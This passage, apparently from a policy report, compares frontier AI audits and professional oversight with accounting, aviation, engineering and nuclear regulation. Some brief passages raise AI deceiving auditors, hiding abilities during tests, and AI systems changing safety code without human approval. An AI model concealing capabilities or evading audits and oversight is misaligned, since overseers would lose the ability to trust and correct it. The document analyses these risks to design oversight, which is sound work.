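The regulator approved a version of the scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. The two-year study was too short to find out whether the people repeating the measurements would eventually collude with the auditors.

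AI would be harder to audit this way. Pollution limits are numbers, and another engineer can repeat a measurement in a day. Companies' AI safety frameworks rarely set numerical limits, and a second auditor would need the same access to the same version of the model to repeat an audit. Auditors would also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such complex work, though these give auditors more time to become attached to the client.

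### Accounting after Enron

American accountants used to discipline themselves. The large firms reviewed one another's quality controls under a programme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In December 2001 Enron, an energy company that had hidden much of its debt, went bankrupt. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Weeks after the bankruptcy, Deloitte, a rival firm, still approved Andersen's quality controls in a peer review.

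In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that oversees the auditors of public companies. The PCAOB decides who may audit these companies, sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and fines them. It answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and only two of its five members may be accountants. Compulsory fees pay for it, so a firm can't weaken it by withdrawing funding.

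Congress restricted the consulting that audit firms could sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress also rejected a requirement that companies change auditors regularly, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of it.

The evidence on the PCAOB is encouraging but incomplete. In 2020, the economists Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett compared auditors whose inspections began at different times. They found that investors reacted more strongly to surprising profit figures once inspections had begun, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is better evidence than a comparison of the years before and after 2002, because the law that created the PCAOB that year also changed much else.

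PCAOB inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 2023, they judged that auditors had too little evidence to support their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the PCAOB picks some audits for their risk. An opinion can also be correct even when the evidence for it is inadequate.

The PCAOB has also had trouble staying independent of the firms it oversees. KPMG, one of the largest, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because former PCAOB employees it had hired helped it learn in advance which of its audits inspectors would examine.

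### Boeing's own employees

A company has even more influence over its inspectors when it employs them. Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX. They were supposed to judge safety as the FAA would, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. Two of the planes later crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

Boeing had good commercial reasons to want an easy certification. Barkett and colleagues explain that if the FAA treated the MAX as a version of the existing 737, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. An employee who pointed out how different the new software was could put that saving at risk. In November 2016, during the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed the employees who did certification work. Congressional investigators later found that 39 per cent of those who answered perceived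 undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA had reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the arrangement had mostly worked for decades. Barkett and colleagues argue that this record was part of the problem, because trust gradually replaced independent checks. In 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and banned their supervisors from interfering with them.

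AI companies have an even greater advantage in expertise. People learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so a government that needs evaluators will be tempted to rely on the companies' own staff. The White House accord sensibly requires an external auditor as well as an internal safety team, but the auditor adds little if it accepts the internal team's claims without checking them.

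### How much an AI auditor can see

Outside testers of AI models usually get much less access than financial auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most had the same access as ordinary users. Tests often took only days and rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and the companies could largely shape the confidential contracts that governed them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture.

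They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much an audit can establish. The costs below are very rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
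| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, records of decisions, and staff in interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records and the computing hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

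Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

The level of the audit would matter in the case of the engineer whose team tested the wrong version of a model. At level 1, an auditor would largely accept the company's account of its tests. At level 2, the auditor would rerun a sample of them and check that the audited model was the one customers were getting. This could reveal the mistake if the faulty test was in the sample.

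An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. The company's best-known product may have strong safeguards while its staff use a more capable internal model with few. The company can make a model more dangerous after the audit by loosening a filter or connecting the model to new tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and audit conclusions to expire when something important changes.

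*Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, so its cost estimates and timetable deserve some caution. The Boeing and Enron cases independently support its argument against letting companies check their own work.

### Credentials and the British plan

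Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, because no law reserves the title. A few bodies offer credentials, and their examinations cover quite different subjects.

| Credential | What the examination covers |
|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors | AI governance and risk, how organisations run AI systems, and audit techniques; candidates must already hold an audit qualification |
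| Lead auditor certificates for the standard ISO/IEC 42001, from training companies such as PECB | How to plan and lead an audit of an organisation's procedures for managing AI |
| AI Governance Professional, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists | AI laws and principles, and how to govern the development and use of AI |

These credentials are useful for checking a bank's lending software or a hospital's records, but they don't show that the holder can tell whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it is hiding that ability during tests. ISO/IEC 42001 also shares a weakness with the chemical industry's code, which is that it mainly specifies procedures. Certification under the chemical code had no measurable effect on serious accidents.

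Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding scheme. All accredited auditors would need basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor.

The UK government's September 2025 roadmap for an AI assurance profession set out three ways of assuring quality, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). Two of them were to certify or register individuals and to have the national accreditation service assess the firms that employ them. But ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector* notes the government's warning that few standards exist for accredited firms to certify against.

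A year later, the consortium BCS chairs was still working on its first-year tasks, according to techUK's *One year on*. The most valuable task may be mapping the information auditors need, because even a well-trained auditor can't do much without the company's records.

techUK itself leads the consortium's industry advisory group. It says that this gives a voice to the companies "building, buying and deploying AI". They know which information they can practically share, but they also have an interest in undemanding audits.

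The government also hopes AI assurance will grow rapidly. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* cites an estimate that the industry contributed £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024 and could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035. It would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year, which would make it hard to train people fast enough to maintain standards.

### Are there enough independent auditors?

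Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

That may be enough for a start. If a level 2 audit took ten people six months, the six companies due to hire auditors by 31 December would need 30 person-years of work for one audit each. If each company released four important models a year and every release needed its own audit, they would need 120 person-years, which would occupy a large part of the field.

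Even fewer auditors are independent of the AI companies they assess. The AI Security Institute doesn't need the companies' money, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it can't compel them to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

Private auditors depend on the fees their clients pay. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that worked only for the accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would exceed that limit, with about 17 per cent of its income coming from each client. It could reduce that share by taking on smaller clients, though auditing them would require different skills. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

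The prospect of a job at an AI company may tempt auditors more than fees do. Frontier companies can offer a good evaluator far more than a non-profit can, and many experts already own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit, and would require people to wait before moving from an auditor to an AI company or the reverse. They would let recent employees do limited technical work on an audit, and would train academics so that more people can do audits.

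There are probably enough people to audit each leading company annually at level 1 or 2, but not to conduct frequent audits under strict independence rules. If governments required too much too soon, companies might hire firms that can produce a report but don't know how to test a model.

### Who should oversee the auditors

An auditor's work needs checking too, and a professional body, a public board or an insurer could do it.

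| Question | Professional body | Public board | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Experienced auditors | The board, with government approval | The insurer, as a condition of cover |
| Who detects bad audits? | Mostly people who complain | Inspectors | The insurer's own experts, or the claims it has to pay |
| Who judges them? | Fellow auditors | The board | The insurer |
| What follows? | Expulsion | Fines, or a ban on auditing | Loss of the insurer's business |

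A professional body is the easiest kind of overseer to set up because it needs no new law. It can train auditors and give them a common standard to cite when resisting pressure from a client. But bodies that wait for complaints receive very few, and an expelled auditor can keep working unless clients or the law require membership. Accountants' record before Enron is also discouraging, even though their profession was far older and better organised than AI auditing is now.

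An insurer has its own money at stake, so if it pays for the audit, the auditor's best way to keep the work is to be accurate. This already works to some extent in nuclear power, where the utilities' insurer sets its premiums partly by the grades INPO's inspectors give. But insurers care only about losses they might have to pay for.

Suppose a policy pays out at most $500 million, a disaster would cost society $50 billion, and a thorough audit would reduce the disaster's yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The audit is worth $2.5 million a year to the insurer (0.005 × $500 million), but $250 million a year to society. The insurer would pay for a $1 million audit but not a $5 million one. It would have no reason to pay for either if the harm came from a weapon that nobody could trace to the model. Some insurers are already trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.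 Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary accidents in the use of AI, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

A public board can inspect audits without waiting for a complaint or a claim, and it can stop a bad auditor from working. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with many board members from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint members, so that no single government would control the board.

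This looks like the best of the three for the gravest risks, but it would take the longest to create. It needs a law, and the American government currently prefers voluntary commitments. Its inspectors would also have to come from the same few hundred people as the auditors. The PCAOB's history also suggests that an AI board should have the power to choose each company's auditor, as Gujarat does for factories using software. Congress withheld that power from the PCAOB.

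## What oversight would have to add for AI

An oversight body copied from another industry would be unprepared for several problems in overseeing frontier AI. Licensing boards, INPO and accounting regulators developed around work that people did themselves, using methods their profession largely agreed on. In frontier AI development, experts disagree about what good safety work looks like, and AI systems do much of the work. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, and models cross borders much more easily than professional licences do.

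### Judging negligence without a settled standard

Missouri could hold the Hyatt engineers negligent because any competent structural engineer would have made sure that someone calculated the strength of the connections. AI safety has few rules as clear as that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced AI safety researchers agree on which of two research proposals is better. An AI model wrote the proposals in answer to questions based mostly on real ones. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

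The researchers' first impressions agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 clear-cut comparisons, in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77 per cent of these choices. A more common measure of agreement gave 83 per cent, but it covered only 50 of the 92 comparisons.

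Discussion did not bring the group as a whole closer together. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of researchers in a different pair, and found 49 per cent agreement overall after the discussions. Agreement rose only where the researcher felt strongly confident, from 59 to 68 per cent.

Suppose a disciplinary panel accuses an engineer of choosing the worse of two safety plans, in a case as clear as those 92. If each independent expert has a 23 per cent chance of preferring the engineer's plan, the engineer has a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.77³) of finding at least one among three experts who will defend it, and a 93 per cent chance among ten. The panel would have to either punish people for choices that respected colleagues would also have made or acquit nearly everyone.

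English courts face a similar problem with doctors. Under a rule from the 1957 case Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment. Bad doctors still lose cases because there are many treatments that no responsible doctor would support, but AI safety researchers have had much less time to rule practices out.

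The study may exaggerate the problem. It covered research proposals, and experts may agree more about whether a model is ready for release. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in AI safety, so most would probably have been too junior for an American engineering licence, which usually requires four years.

The reasons for the disagreements are more useful to a disciplinary panel than the percentages. Baig and colleagues analysed transcripts of the discussions and found that in 17 per cent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know about relevant earlier work. But 23 per cent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 per cent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A panel can fairly discipline someone for approving a release without reading the test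 results, but not for making a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

This is a good reason to judge how engineers reach a decision instead of whether the decision was right. A panel could ask whether the engineer checked which version of the model had been tested, read the results, looked for known problems, and answered objections in writing. If a manager knew that a safety test had used the wrong version and released the model without recording the mistake, the panel could act even if the model later proved harmless. An engineer who did everything properly and still missed a danger would keep their licence.

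One danger is that people will complete the paperwork without thinking. Another, which Barkett and colleagues point out, is that common industry practice becomes the standard where no mature one exists. If every AI company skipped a certain test, a panel that compared an engineer's conduct with that of a typical competent engineer would excuse skipping it.

The panel would therefore need members from outside the industry and the power to decide that common practice was not good enough. It should also publish its reasons. Barkett and colleagues recommend the National Transportation Safety Board as a model. The board investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. An AI panel that worked this way could build up a standard case by case, and near-miss reports would give it cases to study before anyone was hurt.

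A detailed rulebook would be harder to maintain than a set of general duties. The Engineering Council's *Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025) includes a working group's advice against mentioning AI explicitly in Britain's standards of engineering competence, because the text would soon be out of date. A duty to read the test results before approving a release should last much longer than a list of approved tests.

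### Answering for work that an AI system did

Responsible charge is the rule that a named, licensed person must direct the work and answer for it. It assumes that this person can follow what everyone else is doing, which AI makes much harder. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Between July and September, the company's engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

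These figures are only a rough guide. Montoro (2026) notes in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts the increase for the previous quarter at only eightfold, so either output grew more than fivefold in three months or the company changed how it counted. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but somebody has to check the code whether or not it is useful.

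Suppose that in 2024 a supervisor could read one engineer's daily output in 20 minutes. Reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours, so a supervisor with two hours a day to spare could read about 13 per cent of it. A random sample of that size has a 13 per cent chance of including a flaw that occurs in only one place. If the AI system has made the same mistake in ten places, the sample has a 76 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can therefore reveal an AI system's repeated mistakes, but it will usually miss a single hidden flaw.

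The supervisor may not be directing the work either. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a KSL.com report, is about the work of building the company's next models. Engineers in responsible charge have always delegated, but a human assistant has a reputation to protect and may want a licence one day. Punishment has no comparable meaning for an AI system. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten copies checking one another's work are less reassuring than ten people. Supervision becomes easier in one respect, because a company can record every step an AI system takes, which it can't do with an engineer.

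Other AI systems could do much of the checking. A simple program can confirm that a test used the right version of a model, but deciding whether a safety plan is good is harder to automate. In the TASTE study, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices in 60 per cent of the clear-cut comparisons, and most other models did no better than chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals. The gap between models and researchers may close soon, since Fable 5 already reached 69 per cent on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions.

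For now, a signer could use AI to find faults but should make the final judgement personally. Similarly, members of the Engineering Council's working group thought that AI could sort engineers' applications for registration, but that people must make the final decisions. The IET, a British institution, lets applicants use AI if they declare it, and a release file could include a similar declaration.

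Nobody could honestly certify that they had understood every line of code behind a frontier model. But a signer could still certify that:

- People have read all the code that runs safety tests, blocks misuse, keeps logs or limits what AI agents can do.
- No AI system has changed that code without a named person's approval.
- The file states which AI systems wrote and checked the rest, how much of it people sampled, and what they found.
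- The safety tests ran on the version that customers will get, and the signer has read the results.

If the critical code in the first item makes up 5 per cent of the total, reading it takes each engineer 45 minutes a day instead of 15 hours. A professional body or regulator would have to define which code counts as critical, because a company behind schedule would be tempted to narrow the definition. The team would also need a limit on unread critical code, after which it would have to stop adding more. This limit would work like the error budgets software teams use to decide when to delay new features.

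Anthropic says in its prospectus that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. According to Europa Press, the company is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge of development. But it warns that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it may not recognise a sharp acceleration until afterwards. An outside body should therefore help decide in advance how much oversight is "meaningful".

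### When rivals agree to be careful

A company that makes its engineers read more code will fall behind if its rivals don't do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will allow outside evaluators into the company whatever others do, but will slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, Anthropic did delay a model on its own, but only by about six weeks. A longer delay would probably require an agreement between competitors, which might be illegal.

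The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices or limit output. But the subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives are not normally enough. Companies are also generally free to ask the government for laws that would restrict competition.

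If the companies did make an agreement, it might break antitrust law even if it was well meant and written into a code of ethics. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had a rule in its code of ethics that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978, in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, the Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

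The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. The ratings below are approximate, because so much depends on the details.

| Joint action | Effect on competition | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about ways around safeguards | Very little | Low |
| Adopt a common safety test that any company can use | Small, unless the test favours some companies | Fairly low |
| Refuse to deal with a company that fails the test | Could shut out a competitor | Higher |
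| Agree to postpone new models | Customers wait longer for better products | Highest |

The riskiest actions are also the ones that would put the most pressure on a careless company. This partly explains why the Frontier Model Forum shares warnings but does not punish its members.

Before the lawsuit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is probably right about sharing warnings, which the companies already do, but a joint delay would be much riskier without a waiver.

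The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for AI & Antitrust, published in November 2026. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. They have a good case, because an exemption could give large companies cover to coordinate their release dates or agree on a standard that smaller rivals can't afford, the kind of "cartel" that Cohere's chief executive fears. Guidance can give examples of what is allowed, and regulators can issue it without a vote in Congress and revise it quickly. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

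But guidance does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. It would not have stopped the subscribers from suing, and plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can usually recover three times their losses. Guidance might be enough to encourage companies to share warnings and develop common tests, but a cautious lawyer would still advise against a joint delay.

A public authority would therefore be better suited to imposing delays. Companies could give it evidence of the danger, and it could then order all of them to wait, so each would be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise to its rivals. If Congress preferred a waiver, it could require an official to attend the companies' meetings, open the meetings to smaller developers, ban any discussion of prices, and set an expiry date for the waiver.

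### Models that cross borders

An American law would cover only part of the industry. The TASTE study tested models from eight developers, three of them Chinese: Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai). The White House accord binds none of the three. Professional sanctions apply even more narrowly, since each American state licenses its own engineers and the ACM can expel only its members.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to control. A company can repair or withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Some of those people will remove the safeguards, and they may live anywhere and need not belong to any profession.

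The engineer who approves the release may be the last person a professional body can hold responsible. For a downloadable model, that engineer should have to certify that the company also tested it with the safeguards removed and made its decision assuming the release would be permanent. If the company tested the wrong version, a four-day delay to repeat the tests is justified because nobody can undo the release.

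A country can also make safety rules a condition of supplying a model there. The EU does this for general-purpose models, even free ones, though its AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk". Such rules are harder to enforce against a foreign company that gives its model away and earns nothing in the EU.

Professional standards can cross borders to some extent. Under the Washington Accord of 1989, national bodies in countries including the United States, Britain and China recognise one another's accreditation of engineering degrees. The agreement covers education but not licences or discipline, so an engineer who has lost a licence in one country may still be able to work in another. An AI version could start with a shared record of disciplinary decisions, which each country's professional body would check before registering someone.

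Peer inspection also happens across borders. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends experts to review plants around the world. American and Chinese AI companies seem unlikely to open their records to each other in the same way, at least before a comparable disaster.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. AI companies could therefore start by sharing simpler information that reveals little, such as a warning that some test software doesn't record which model version it has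 loaded.

Governments could also control what developers need to build models. Hatz discusses "Chips for Peace", a proposal under which participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of advanced chips to countries that stayed outside. The proposal could affect companies that no professional body can reach, but not models that people have already downloaded. Countries outside the group might also see it as an attempt to hold them back. By one account in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected American plans for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s because it saw them that way.

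### Is nuclear power a misleading comparison?

Many critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history, summarises the critics' objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI development is digital and hard to detect, and private organisations do much of it. AI is also changing quickly in ways that are hard to predict, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

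These objections apply most strongly to comparisons with weapons. A nuclear power plant is a civilian machine run for profit, so it resembles an AI company more than a missile does. But AI mostly lacks the conditions that James Ellis thought had helped INPO succeed, such as little competition and few secrets. A reactor also stays where it was built, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes.

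Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly. It can give people terms for describing a problem, show which policies would fail, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. After the Second World War, for example, governments seriously considered handing the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, an idea that might otherwise have seemed absurd. If a policy worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI, finding out why is also informative.

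This is a reasonable defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it does not make INPO's success strong evidence that peer inspection would work for AI. Hatz's review can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because it included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and writers who found the comparison useless would seldom have written such a work.

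A company could also exploit the comparison by announcing an "INPO for AI" that copied the inspections but had no regulator behind it. Anyone borrowing an institution should therefore check whether AI has the conditions that made the original work. Pilots send reports to NASA partly because the FAA can waive their penalties, and utilities take INPO seriously partly because it can raise a problem with the NRC. Legislators could create equivalents of both arrangements for AI, but they would find it much harder to recreate the lack of competition that allowed utilities to help one another without losing customers.
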